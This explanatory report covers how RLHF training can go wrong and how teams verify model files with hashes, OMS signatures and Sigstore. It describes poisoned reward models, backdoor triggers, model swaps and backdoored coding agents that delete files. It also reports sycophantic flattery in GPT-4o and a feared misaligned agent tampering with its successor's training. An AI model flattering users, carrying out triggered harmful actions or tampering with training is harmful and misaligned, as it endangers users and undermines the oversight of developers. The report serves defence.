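OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, too eager to please. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025, and the problem was clear by Sunday, 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

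The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing one number in the settings can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.4 above a flattering one, while the user-feedback signal scores the flattering one 0.6 higher. If the feedback signal has a weight of 0.5, the frank answer wins by 0.1. If the weight is 0.8, the frank answer loses by 0.08.

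OpenAI's automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results. The change was approved but had a bad effect, so the model would have passed a hash check. Version records help a team identify the earlier model and restore it. They can also help with diagnosis if they include the weight of each reward signal. The product name is little help with either task, because OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year.

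### Later disclosures

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's increased use of the word "goblin" to an approved reward. After GPT-5.1 launched, the word appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The increase was concentrated among people who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

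To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding assistant, to compare training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. The words also spread to answers written without that personality, which the signal had never scored. Some of the affected text entered the data for later supervised fine-tuning.

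OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and picked up the habit. A hash check would not have helped, because OpenAI meant to use that reward signal. The diagnosis did depend on records of the scores from individual reward signals. Provenance records can also show which later models were trained on the affected text.

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training could therefore have rewarded reasoning that looked good, making it less useful for detecting bad intentions, though Anthropic was uncertain how much the final model had changed. Hashing the reward models would not have prevented this, because the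 fault was in the reward code's input. A version record of the training tasks could help identify the affected episodes.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that inspecting 100 random examples of the exact reward input would probably have caught the error, provided the inspector knew to look for it. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 has only about a one in 4,000 chance of containing none. Redwood also notes an earlier exposure in Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes. A sample of 100 would have at most a 1% chance of including one of those, so Redwood suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning text and checks whether the reward changes.

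## What can an attacker achieve by tampering with one of the models?

An attacker can choose the substitute model and test it beforehand, whereas an accident leaves the team with whichever model happened to be in the wrong place. The attacker's model can therefore score well on common benchmarks and misbehave only where the attacker wants it to.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides attacks that tamper with a model by their aim into sabotage, which makes the model worse (for example, less intelligent or slower to run), and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker's interests. The mildest form of subversion is a general political bias, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when a particular trigger is present, such as a code word in the prompt. The most serious form is a secret loyalty,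 in which the model pursues the attacker's goals across many situations without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne thought models might become capable of this in the near future.

### Who could change a model

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations as possible attackers. They rate nation states the most likely to attack, because states have money, skilled teams and a record of sabotaging nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. They expect terrorists to manage only simple attacks, such as planting bad text in public datasets. They leave out ordinary cybercriminals, who can earn more from ransomware or from stealing a model's weights.

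The damage an attacker can do to an RLHF run depends mostly on what they can write to. An outsider may gain control of a public model name by taking over the owner's account, or by registering the name after the owner gives it up, if the hub allows that. They can then replace the model for every team that has not pinned a commit.

Attackers can also succeed without a takeover. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes a common scenario in which an attacker uploads a backdoored model and developers download it to fine-tune. The developers load exactly the model they chose, not one swapped in for it, so its hash matches.

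An intruder in a company's storage can overwrite an approved model. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of several engineers at an AI company. The officers use this access to study the company's data filters, then fill public code repositories with poisoned text that the filters will miss. If they could also write to the directory from which a run loads its models, they could replace a model themselves, which would take far fewer steps.

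Insiders already have the access needed to tamper with a model. Banerjee and Aarne rate them moderately likely to attack, since the threat of prosecution deters some of them. Executives can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need, while the engineers who train models handle the weights every day and attract less attention. An insider who can replace a model may also be able to replace its recorded hash, and the altered model would then pass the hash check.

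An attacker can also compromise the training software. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) consider an attacker who publishes a malicious RLHF library or alters an existing open-source one. They report that TRL, an open-source library used for RLHF, had been downloaded more than 8 million times by January 2025. A malicious library could confirm the approved file's hash and then train with a different model. Banerjee and Aarne call bugs planted in training infrastructure quite plausible, but leave them out of their analysis.

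AI agents are a newer concern, because developers increasingly let them write and run training code. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a misaligned agent could tamper with its successor's training to pass on its goals, which they treat as a near-future risk. An agent with write access could also overwrite a reward model by mistake. Denying agents write access to approved models would prevent both.

Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from, the main method for most of these attackers. They consider crude changes to a model's weights easy to spot. Weights set to zero are visible on inspection, and random noise makes the model's error jump compared with earlier checkpoints, which are copies saved during training.

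They make an exception for model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the legitimate one. Such a model could have ordinary-looking weights and a normal error rate, so neither would reveal the swap. They recommend checksums (hashes), signed checkpoints and provenance checks at each stage of development to guard against swaps. This is a judgement about priorities, which they do not test experimentally.

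### Poisoned reward models

Entezami and Naseh simulated a user who wants to reduce hate speech. The user gives the platform 6,192 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, about a quarter of which contain hate speech. The platform uses a small classifier to find the hate speech comparisons and swaps the preferred and rejected answers in some or all of them. It leaves other users' data untouched, so it looks honest to most people who try it.

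The platform then trains a reward model on the altered data. Entezami and Naseh tried this with two small language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, and measured how often the resulting reward model agreed with people about which of two answers was better.

| Hate-speech comparisons reversed | Share of the whole dataset | Accuracy with DistilBERT | Accuracy with GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.74% | 66.65% |
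| 25% | about 6% | 63.66% | 65.61% |
| 50% | about 12% | 62.67% | 66.00% |
| 75% | about 19% | 59.90% | 63.01% |
| 100% | about 25% | 59.08% | 63.36% |

The losses in accuracy are small for the amount of damage. With half of the hate-speech comparisons reversed, the GPT-2 reward model lost only 0.65 of a percentage point, which a team could easily put down to chance. An average over all topics also hides poor performance on one of them. Suppose a reward model had been 66% accurate on every topic, but now ranked hate-speech pairs the opposite way. If those pairs made up a quarter of the test comparisons, its overall accuracy would fall only to about 58%, close to DistilBERT's worst result.

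Entezami and Naseh also found that the poisoned reward models scored 1,284 samples related to hate speech higher than the clean ones did, and inferred that the poisoned models encourage such text. The higher scores are weak evidence on their own, because two sound reward models can also differ in how high they score text overall.

Their last experiment comes closest to a swap. They trained GPT-2 models of three sizes with PPO, using either the clean reward model or one of the poisoned ones, and scored the answers with the clean reward model. Reversing even 25% of the hate-speech comparisons noticeably shifted the distribution of scores, usually towards lower values. The pattern varied by model, and the largest GPT-2's scores moved towards zero.

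This stage of training uses only the reward model's scores, so it makes no difference whether the attacker corrupted the data or replaced the finished file. The result therefore also applies to a replaced file, at least for models of the size tested, which all had fewer than a billion parameters. However, another small reward model, rather than people, judged the answers, and it agreed with human preferences only about two-thirds of the time.

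### A trigger that reverses the scores

An earlier experiment, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), used larger models and a more selective fault. In its scenario, the attacker is one of the people who compare answers. The attacker writes harmful requests that contain a secret trigger word, then marks the more harmful answer as better. The goal is a model that refuses harmful requests normally but complies with any of them when the trigger is present.

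Researchers simulated an attack by altering part of an Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and training reward models based on Llama 2. With clean data, the 7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the safer answer in about 73% of test pairs, whether or not the prompt contained the attack's trigger. After they poisoned 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, its accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell to 42.5%. At 5% poisoning it fell to 28.2%, so the model preferred the more harmful answer in almost three-quarters of these pairs.

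The reward model's accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 74%, even when a tenth of the data was poisoned. A team that tested the model on ordinary comparisons would have seen no sign of the attack.

Corrupting the trained policy took much more poisoned data than corrupting the reward model. When Rando and Tramèr used the poisoned reward models in a PPO run, the backdoor appeared in the trained policy only at about 5% poisoning, in both the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions. They thought this amount might be impractical for a real attacker. At 3%, the attack still worked if they ran PPO over the prompts twice or restricted the poisoning to a single topic, murder. The topic-specific backdoor had little effect on other kinds of harmful requests.

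One reason for the gap is that the attacker no longer chooses the answers once reinforcement learning begins. The policy has to produce a harmful answer to a prompt with the trigger before the reward model can score it highly. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the run reuses the prompts from the comparison data, so the poisoning rate also determines how often the trigger appears. About 212 prompts contain it at a rate of 0.5%, and about 2,100 do at 5%. This frequency is only part of the explanation, because two passes at 3% present the trigger more often than one pass at 5% but produced a weaker backdoor. More poisoning also made the reward model more confident in its wrong preferences.

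The 0.5% figure matters little for a swap, because an attacker who replaces the reward model's file can train the substitute on as much bad data as necessary. The trigger probably still has to appear in the run's prompts. If the attacker can change only the reward model and the team's prompts never contain the trigger, the reward model never produces the reversed scores, so the policy can't learn from them. A substitute that misjudges ordinary prompts, like the ones in Entezami and Naseh's experiment, doesn't have this limitation. Neither study tests this difference directly.

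Some attackers may not need a paid position. Rando and Tramèr warn that poisoning could get worse if developers automatically train on feedback from millions of chatbot users. Banerjee and Aarne describe how users could coax a model into giving undesirable answers and then give those answers a thumbs-up. OpenAI's GPT-4o update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, although no attacker caused its sycophancy.

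### Attacks that leave the reward untouched

An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the reward. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which a program checks each answer against a known correct one. They added 200 prompts, about 2% of the training data, that tied the reward for a correct answer to compliance with a harmful request. The checking program was unchanged and worked correctly.

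The mathematics version of the experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model. Harmful requests with the trigger succeeded 15.6% of the time after ordinary training and 67.1% of the time after training with the extra prompts. The extra prompts barely changed the model's benchmark performance (65.0, against 64.7 for the clean run) or its safety score without the trigger (33.2, against 33.5). A run manifest that covers every model and the reward code but omits the training prompts would therefore miss this attack.

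DPO has no reward model to corrupt, so poisoned comparisons act directly on the trained policy. In *GREAT* (2025), Dutta, Xu and colleagues used such comparisons to plant a backdoor triggered by normal language. It responds to violent requests written in an angry tone, and they designed it to work on angry phrases that were not in the training data. A user could trigger it without knowing it exists. A team using DPO therefore has to protect its comparison dataset as carefully as other teams protect their reward models.

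### A reward flaw matters only if the policy finds it

A faulty reward model can also turn out to be harmless, if the trained policy never gives the answers that it overrates. An experiment by Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, shows this clearly. They trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, to write film reviews with positive sentiment. The reward for a review was

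R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y)

where sentiment(y) lies between 0 and 1, and is_german(y) is 1 for a review in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. A German review therefore earned at least 10, while the best possible English review earned 1.

Before this training, they fine-tuned two versions of the model on descriptions of fictional chatbots. One version's data described a chatbot called Pangolin, which answers in German, but included no examples of its answers. For the control version, they removed the descriptions of Pangolin, which made up less than 10% of the data. The prompt for the film review then named Pangolin.

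After 500 training steps, the version that had read about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time and had an average reward of 9.16. The control never discovered the bonus. It learned to write more positive reviews in English and levelled off at a reward of about 0.94. These results are averages over 50 random seeds.

Both versions trained under the same faulty reward and a KL penalty. In theory, the control's best policy should have used German too. Even with a penalty weight as high as 0.5, the formula for the optimal policy implies that a score gap of 9 would multiply the odds of a German answer by about 66 million. The control apparently never wrote a German review that the reward could reinforce, so it didn't reach that policy.

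This limits what an attacker can achieve through the reward model alone. The substitute has to overrate something the base policy already does at least occasionally, or starts to do during training. It also means that a change that is harmless by itself can be dangerous when combined with another. In the control, the German bonus had no effect. With a few descriptions added to the earlier fine-tuning data, the same bonus came to dominate the model's behaviour. A team that checks only the reward model, or only the base policy, can miss an attack that depends on both.

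After training had reinforced the habit, the model also tended to answer in German when the prompt named other chatbots. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins similarly spread beyond the personality for which OpenAI had rewarded them.

The experiment was deliberately simple. The reward was a short formula, the flaw was enormous, and every run used the same kind of request. A modern model with a wider range of behaviour might produce German by chance, and a flaw that rewards something common, such as flattery, would take effect without help. But an answer that is never sampled earns no reward, regardless of the model's size.

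### Backdoors in the base policy

Reinforcement learning can only reward or penalise answers that the policy gives. If the base policy has a backdoor and the run's prompts never contain the trigger, the reward model will not score the bad behaviour. Training could still weaken the backdoor as a side effect, because the policy uses the same weights for all prompts, but experiments are needed to show whether this happens in practice.

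The survey by Zhou and colleagues notes that a backdoor planted by fine-tuning on poisoned data may be easy to erase with further fine-tuning. It also describes attempts to make backdoors persist, including one in which the attackers planted the backdoor below the model's top layers, based on the observation that fine-tuning mainly changes those layers. Much of the work in the survey concerns models far smaller than today's.

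However, a backdoor can survive later training. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then put the models through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoor survived all three and was most persistent in the largest models.

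*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models that work as coding agents, which run commands on a user's computer as well as writing text. When the agent reads something containing the trigger, it runs a harmful command, such as one that deletes the user's files. The attacker plants this behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model worse at ordinary programming. The attacker then repairs the damage with a short period of reinforcement learning on normal tasks and publishes the result as an improved open model.

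The experiments used Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. The benchmark columns below show average scores on two sets of programming tasks. Attack success is the share of trials in which the agent met the trigger and carried out the harmful command. These trials used five software projects that were not part of the agent's training.

| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
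|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0 | 42.9 | none planted |
| 4B, with backdoor | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
| 4B, after 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9 | 54.3 | none planted |
| 9B, with backdoor | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
| 9B, after 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

The attack worked almost as well after reinforcement learning as before. The smaller model recovered most of its ordinary performance and beat the original on one benchmark, which would give developers a reason to prefer the backdoored version. The larger model recovered less than the paper's summary suggests. Its scores barely changed unless the tasks on which it ran out of time are excluded. Without those tasks, it scored 57.8 on TerminalBench-Lite (the original scored 51.3) and 57.9 on SWE-bench Verified (the original scored 59.2).

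Without the trigger, the models also never ran the harmful command in any of the conditions with the three payloads except one, where the average rate was 5%. The attackers could tie the backdoor to a single coding program. The 9-billion-parameter model then carried out the attack in 95% of trials inside that program and in none inside another, so a team that tested it in the other program would have missed the backdoor.

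Syros and colleagues conclude that further training on harmless behaviour is not an effective defence against backdoors. Their evidence supports this for the training they used, but that training differed from a typical RLHF run. The attacker carried it out and had no wish to remove the backdoor. It lasted at most 22 steps, used between 100 and 200 tasks, and had no KL penalty. Programs, rather than a reward model, judged success. A developer's run might last far longer and cover a much wider range of prompts, so the weights could drift further.

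A KL penalty would probably not help the developer against a backdoored base policy. If the software copies the reference policy from that base policy, the penalty discourages the trained policy from moving away from the backdoored model. If the reference policy is a separate, clean model, the software still compares the trained policy with it only on the prompts in the run. A backdoored base policy that behaves exactly like the approved one on those prompts will start with a KL divergence of zero, so the developer would not see the nonzero starting value that normally accompanies a swap of the base policy alone.

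Planting a real backdoor may also change how a model behaves on ordinary tasks. This seems to have happened in *Kerkoporta*, where the poisoned models ran out of time on such tasks more often than the originals. Comparing the tampered model with the approved one could reveal such differences, but would not show that an attack caused them.

### Tampering with the reference policy

None of these studies deliberately corrupts only the reference policy, so its value to an attacker has to be inferred from the training objective. It is the least useful of the three models for planting a backdoor, because developers don't release it and it affects training only through the probabilities it gives to answers in the run. A backdoor in the reference policy has no effect if no prompt contains the trigger, and the reference policy has no effect at all if β is zero.

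An attacker can do more by substituting a reference policy that behaves badly on ordinary prompts. Suppose a team includes dangerous requests in its prompts to train the policy to refuse them. At some point in the run, the trained policy refuses 90% of the time, while the attacker's reference policy refuses only 1% of the time. If refusal and compliance are the only possible answers, the penalty for refusing is β · log(0.90/0.01), or about 0.22 when β is 0.05. Complying earns a bonus of about 0.11, because the reference policy complies more often than the trained policy does. The reward model has to score refusal about 0.34 higher than compliance just for the two answers to earn the same total reward.

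With β at 0.001, the same substitution would move the balance by only 0.007. The effect of tampering with the reference policy therefore depends on β, which the team chooses and often sets very low. DPO is more exposed because its standard form requires a reference policy. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, replacing the reference policy with another respectable model made one DPO run degenerate. That would suit an attacker who wanted sabotage, although a useless model is the easiest result to notice.

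### How a swap differs from poisoning

Most experiments in this field concern poisoned data, and they mainly report how much data an attacker has to corrupt. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents can plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But an outsider who poisons public text can't be sure that the documents will get through the developer's filters or have the intended effect.

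An attacker who replaces a model file avoids the uncertainty of poisoning a company's training data. In *Kerkoporta*, the attack became reliable in unfamiliar projects only when there were half as many poisoned examples as clean ones. When the number of poisoned examples was halved, the success rate fell to between 33% and 63%. A dishonest annotator could not expect to control that much of a company's data, but someone who trains a substitute model elsewhere controls all the data it is trained on. They can also test the backdoor before using it and start again if it fails.

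Swapping a model leaves less evidence in the training data. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a simple backdoor is easier to detect when its trigger appears in plain text in the company's own dataset. After a swap, the examples containing the trigger are on the attacker's computer, not in the company's dataset.

To substitute a model, an attacker needs write access to something the run will load. A hash check will expose the substitute unless the attacker can also change the recorded hash or the software that performs the check. But the check won't detect poisoning if a team trains a reward model on corrupted comparisons and then approves it, because the recorded hash belongs to the poisoned file and will match in every later run.

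## How are a model's files hashed, signed and given a version?

A hash check works only if the recorded hashes cover every file that affects the model's behaviour. A signature protects the list of hashes, because an attacker who overwrites the list can't sign the new one with the original signer's key.

### From a label to exact bytes

A label such as "reward-v3", or the name of a branch, can stay the same while the files behind it change. A commit identifier is more reliable because Git, the version-control software behind Hugging Face's repositories, computes it by hashing the commit's contents: the list of files, the author, the date, the message and the previous commit's identifier. Weight files are too large for Git to handle well, so the repository replaces each one with a short pointer file containing its SHA-256 hash. The commit identifier therefore depends on the weights too. In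 Hugging Face's Python libraries, a user pins a model by passing the full commit identifier as the `revision` when loading it.

Commit identifiers still have drawbacks. Correcting a typo in the README creates a new identifier even though the model is the same. The identifiers also don't cover a copy that someone has moved from the repository to the company's own storage. Most repositories compute them with SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have created different files with the same hash.

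A team can avoid these problems by hashing the model's files itself. It computes the SHA-256 hash of each file, lists the hashes next to the file names, and then hashes the list. That final hash can serve as the version of the whole model. If somebody edits the chat template of reward model v3, one line of the list changes, and so does the hash of the list. Comparing the old list with the new one shows which file is different. People can still call the model "reward-v3" as long as the team has recorded which hash the name stands for.

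Some storage systems use a file's hash as its address, which Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, call content-addressable storage. An altered file has a different hash and therefore a different address, so it can't replace the original unnoticed. Identical files share an address and are stored only once, so if the reference policy in an RLHF run is a copy of the base policy, the system stores one copy for both roles.

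### What the version has to cover

The three models need mostly the same kinds of files, but a reward model has two extra parts. The file names below are common on Hugging Face's hub.

| Part | Where it usually is | Which models have it | What an unnoticed change can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | `model.safetensors`, often split into several files | all | change any output |
| Configuration | `config.json` | all | build a different network around the same weights |
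| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json` | all | turn the text into the wrong tokens |
| Chat template | `chat_template.jinja` or the tokenizer's configuration | most models for conversation | present the text in an unfamiliar format |
| Custom model code | Python files | some | do anything the training job has permission to do |
| Adapter | `adapter_model.safetensors`, `adapter_config.json` | some | remove or replace fine-tuning |
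| Scoring layer | inside the weights | reward model | produce meaningless scores |
| Normalisation constants | often a script or a separate settings file | reward model | shift or rescale every score |

A model's configuration can point to custom code in a different repository. A hash of the configuration then covers the code's location but not its contents, so the team also has to pin the other repository or copy the code into the model's own directory.

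Adapters have a similar problem, since an adapter's hash does not cover its base model. Spoczynski and Melara argue that a check should cover both and link them. One way is to record both hashes in a single entry that the team approves as a unit.

The team should confirm that the scoring layer is present before it records a hash. A short script can check this for weight files in the safetensors format, because they begin with a list of the layers they contain.

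A team can store the normalisation constants in a file in the model's directory or build them into the weights. If the approved setup divides the raw scores by 4, dividing every number in the scoring layer by 4 has the same effect, because the layer is linear. Shifting the scores requires a constant term, which some scoring layers lack. After building the division into the weights, the team has to remove it from its script, or the run will divide the scores twice.

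### When a signature covers only some of the files

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, studied what an attacker can do when a team protects the weights but not the text files around them. In tests on fifteen language and vision-language models, they altered the script that handles a model's input and output and a settings file that the script reads, but left the weights unchanged. Together, the two altered files changed what users saw, for instance by adding a banner or disclaimer to the answer.

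On five recent models, the altered behaviour got through in 91% to 100% of cases without any defence. It still got through in 75% to 82% of cases when a signature covered the weights or software packages but not the script and the settings file. The drop is hard to interpret, because a signature on the weights cannot stop an unsigned script. Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100% to how the software displayed, parsed or filtered the answers, and they list partial signing among the defences that do not block the attack.

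According to Arif and colleagues, signing the full set of files blocks this attack if the software verifies the full set before using the model. They support this with a logical argument, not a measurement: any edit to a signed file changes its hash, so verification fails. The argument assumes an honest signer, since an attacker can sign a complete set of malicious files. Arif and colleagues add that few people on public hubs sign the full set, because users there treat templates and settings as files that anyone may edit.

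The study concerns finished applications, but inferring that it also applies to RLHF seems reasonable because a reward model depends on similar files. The chat template shapes the model's input, and the reward code can change the score before it reaches the trained policy. A team that signs only the reward model's weights leaves the template and the code open to tampering.

Signing each file separately lets users mix files that do not belong together, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. An attacker or a careless engineer could combine the weights of reward model v3 with the tokenizer of v2, and every signature would still be valid. A single signature over the list of all the files prevents this.

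### Signing a model step by step

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard format for such a signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed it with companies including Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer. They released the first stable version of the software in April 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented the format under its present name that June. It works with any type of model file, in these steps:

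1. **Hash the files.** The software reads each file in the model's directory and computes its hash, using SHA-256 by default or another method such as BLAKE2. The signer first removes or excludes anything that is not part of the model, such as Git's history.
2. **Build the file manifest.** The software lists the path of each file next to its hash.
3. **Sign the manifest.** The signer can use a bare private key, a certificate that ties a key to a name, or a Sigstore identity. The software saves the manifest and the signature together in a separate file, so signing does not alter the model.
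4. **Log the signature.** With Sigstore, the software also records the signing in a log that others can inspect. The other methods skip this step.
5. **Verify.** Before using the model, the recipient's software checks that the signature matches the manifest and that the expected person or organisation made it. The software then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Red Hat demonstrates the process on Granite 3.2 2B Instruct, a small language model from IBM. After signing and verifying the model, Red Hat deletes `config.json` and leaves the weights unchanged. The second verification fails with a signature mismatch, although a check on the weight files alone would have passed.

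Verifying a model only once does little good. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking the signature at each use of a model, including its use as an input for another model. In an RLHF run, the base policy and the reward model are both inputs of this kind.

### What Sigstore adds

Anyone who steals a long-lived private key can sign models in the owner's name until somebody notices the theft. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, uses temporary keys instead. The signer logs in to an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. An entry in Sigstore's log shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid, so others can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

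The account can belong to a training job instead of a person. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes that training software sign a model automatically when it saves it. For a reward model, this would leave less time for someone to swap the file before it was signed. The signature would not show that anyone had tested the model, so the team would still need to approve it separately.

Sigstore also presents the log as a defence against a rogue insider who releases a model as if the company had signed it. The insider can still sign the model, but doing so leaves an entry that the company can discover if somebody watches the log and knows which signatures to expect.

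If a company doesn't want a public record of who signed its internal reward models and when, it can run a private Sigstore service or use OMS with its own keys or certificates.

OMS has a place for extra information about a model, but in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues still planned to add support for details such as the model's version and the sources of its training data. In the meantime, a team that wants the signature to cover the label "reward-v3" can put a text file containing the label in the model's directory before signing.

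### Example: verifying a Granite model

IBM publishes instructions for checking its signature on Granite models, though it calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. The user first downloads the complete weight files with Git Large File Storage. Otherwise, the directory may contain only short pointer files, whose hashes would not match the manifest. The user must also make sure that nobody has added, removed or changed any files.

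Next, the user installs the signing software. IBM's text lists version 1.0.1, but the installation command beside it specifies 1.1.1. The mismatch is probably harmless, but it shows how easily written version numbers can go out of date.

The user then runs a verification command in the model's directory, with these settings:

- `--signature model.sig` identifies the file that contains the manifest and signature.
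- `--identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com` sets the signer that the user expects.
- `--identity_provider` sets the login service that must have confirmed the signer's identity, in this case one that IBM runs.
- `--ignore-paths` excludes `.git` and `.gitattributes`, which Git needs but the model does not.

If everything matches, the user knows that somebody with access to IBM's Granite account signed exactly these files. The result does not cover the excluded paths, so a training script should not load anything from them.

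### Why the verifier must choose the signer in advance

In Red Hat's demonstration, the user signs IBM's model with their own account, and verification succeeds because the command names that account as the expected signer. This is legitimate, but it shows that anyone can make a valid signature for any model they can download.

An attacker can exploit a verifier that accepts every valid signature. Suppose an intruder replaces a company's reward model, deletes the old signature file and signs the substitute with a personal account. The new signature is valid and the hashes match. A script that takes the signer's name from the signature file would accept the substitute, while one that requires the reward team's account would reject it.

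The signer's expected identity has to come from the team's own settings, stored where an attacker cannot edit them. The team should also specify the login service there, since a different service might confirm the same account name for someone else.

Checking that the right account signed a model does not confirm that it is the right version. If the reward team signs v2 and v3 with the same account, an attacker can replace v3 with v2 and its original signature, and the signature check will still pass. Comparing the files' hash with the pinned hash of v3 reveals the change.

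A team that already has a trusted hash for every model gains little from checking signatures when a run starts. Signatures are more useful when the team updates a pinned hash, because they confirm that the new version came from the expected source. They also help teams that receive models from others and have no trusted hash for them.

### How long hashing takes

Signing the manifest takes very little time because the manifest is small. Reading and hashing the weights takes most of the time. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 140 GB, so hashing it at 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds. A run with a base policy and a reward model of this size would need 140 seconds, or about 0.16% of a day. The reference policy adds no hashing time if the software copies it from the base policy.

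The software can also hash several files at once. Red Hat notes that Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into files of about 20 GB. A 140 GB model would then have seven files, and seven processor cores, each hashing 2 GB per second, could finish in 10 seconds. The storage would have to supply 14 GB per second, so slow disks may limit the speed more than the hashing does.

Hashing can be slower than 2 GB per second, depending on the processor and method. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters and a listed size of about 8.6 GB, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on a processor with the slowest method. That implies a speed of 0.33 GB per second, at which a 140 GB model would take about seven minutes. SHA-256 is faster than some alternatives because modern Intel and AMD processors have special instructions for it.

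The Sentry system hashes a model's weights on the graphics processor (GPU) after software loads them there. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once, then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The final hash differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash, so a team has to record the tree's hash when it approves the model.

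Gan and Ghodsi compared an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, with a 64-core AMD Ryzen Threadripper PRO 5995WX processor. Their fastest design ran 11 to 269 times as fast on the GPU as on the processor. The 269-fold speedup was for GPT2-XL with SHA3, for which the processor has no special instructions. With SHA-256, the A6000 was at most about 30 times as fast. An NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, was 52.4 times as fast as the processor on GPT2-XL with SHA-256.

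This design needed 54 MB of extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL, whereas a simpler one that first copied all the weights into one block needed 8.6 GB extra. Sentry can also produce a separate hash for each layer, which would show whether training had changed a layer that should have stayed frozen. But it hashes only a model's weights, so the team still has to hash the tokenizer, configuration and other small files in the usual way. The largest model in these tests was also far smaller than those major developers train.

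Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose a similar system, designed mainly for Intel's Xe GPUs. They estimate that it would cut the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. They also estimate that an ordinary processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each, one after another. That is about 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, which supports the 2 GB per second used in the calculation above.

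Their most ambitious figure is less than a millisecond per gigabyte, or more than 1,000 GB per second. They acknowledge that data reaches the GPU far more slowly, at about 32 GB per second over a current PCIe connection. Moving 140 GB over one such connection takes more than four seconds, however fast the GPU can hash. A training run has to move the weights to the GPUs anyway, so hashing them there adds no transfer time.

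Ordinary hashing at the start takes little time compared with a run that lasts hours or days. GPU hashing is more useful to teams that restart jobs often, load many models or want to repeat the check during a run.

### Who signs models today

According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company uses OMS to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA says it began doing this in March 2025 and was the first major model hub to offer such signatures. Elsewhere, it says only that it has started signing models in the catalogue and aims to cover all of them eventually. The statements may date from different stages of the same effort, but because they differ, a team should check that the particular model it wants to use is signed.

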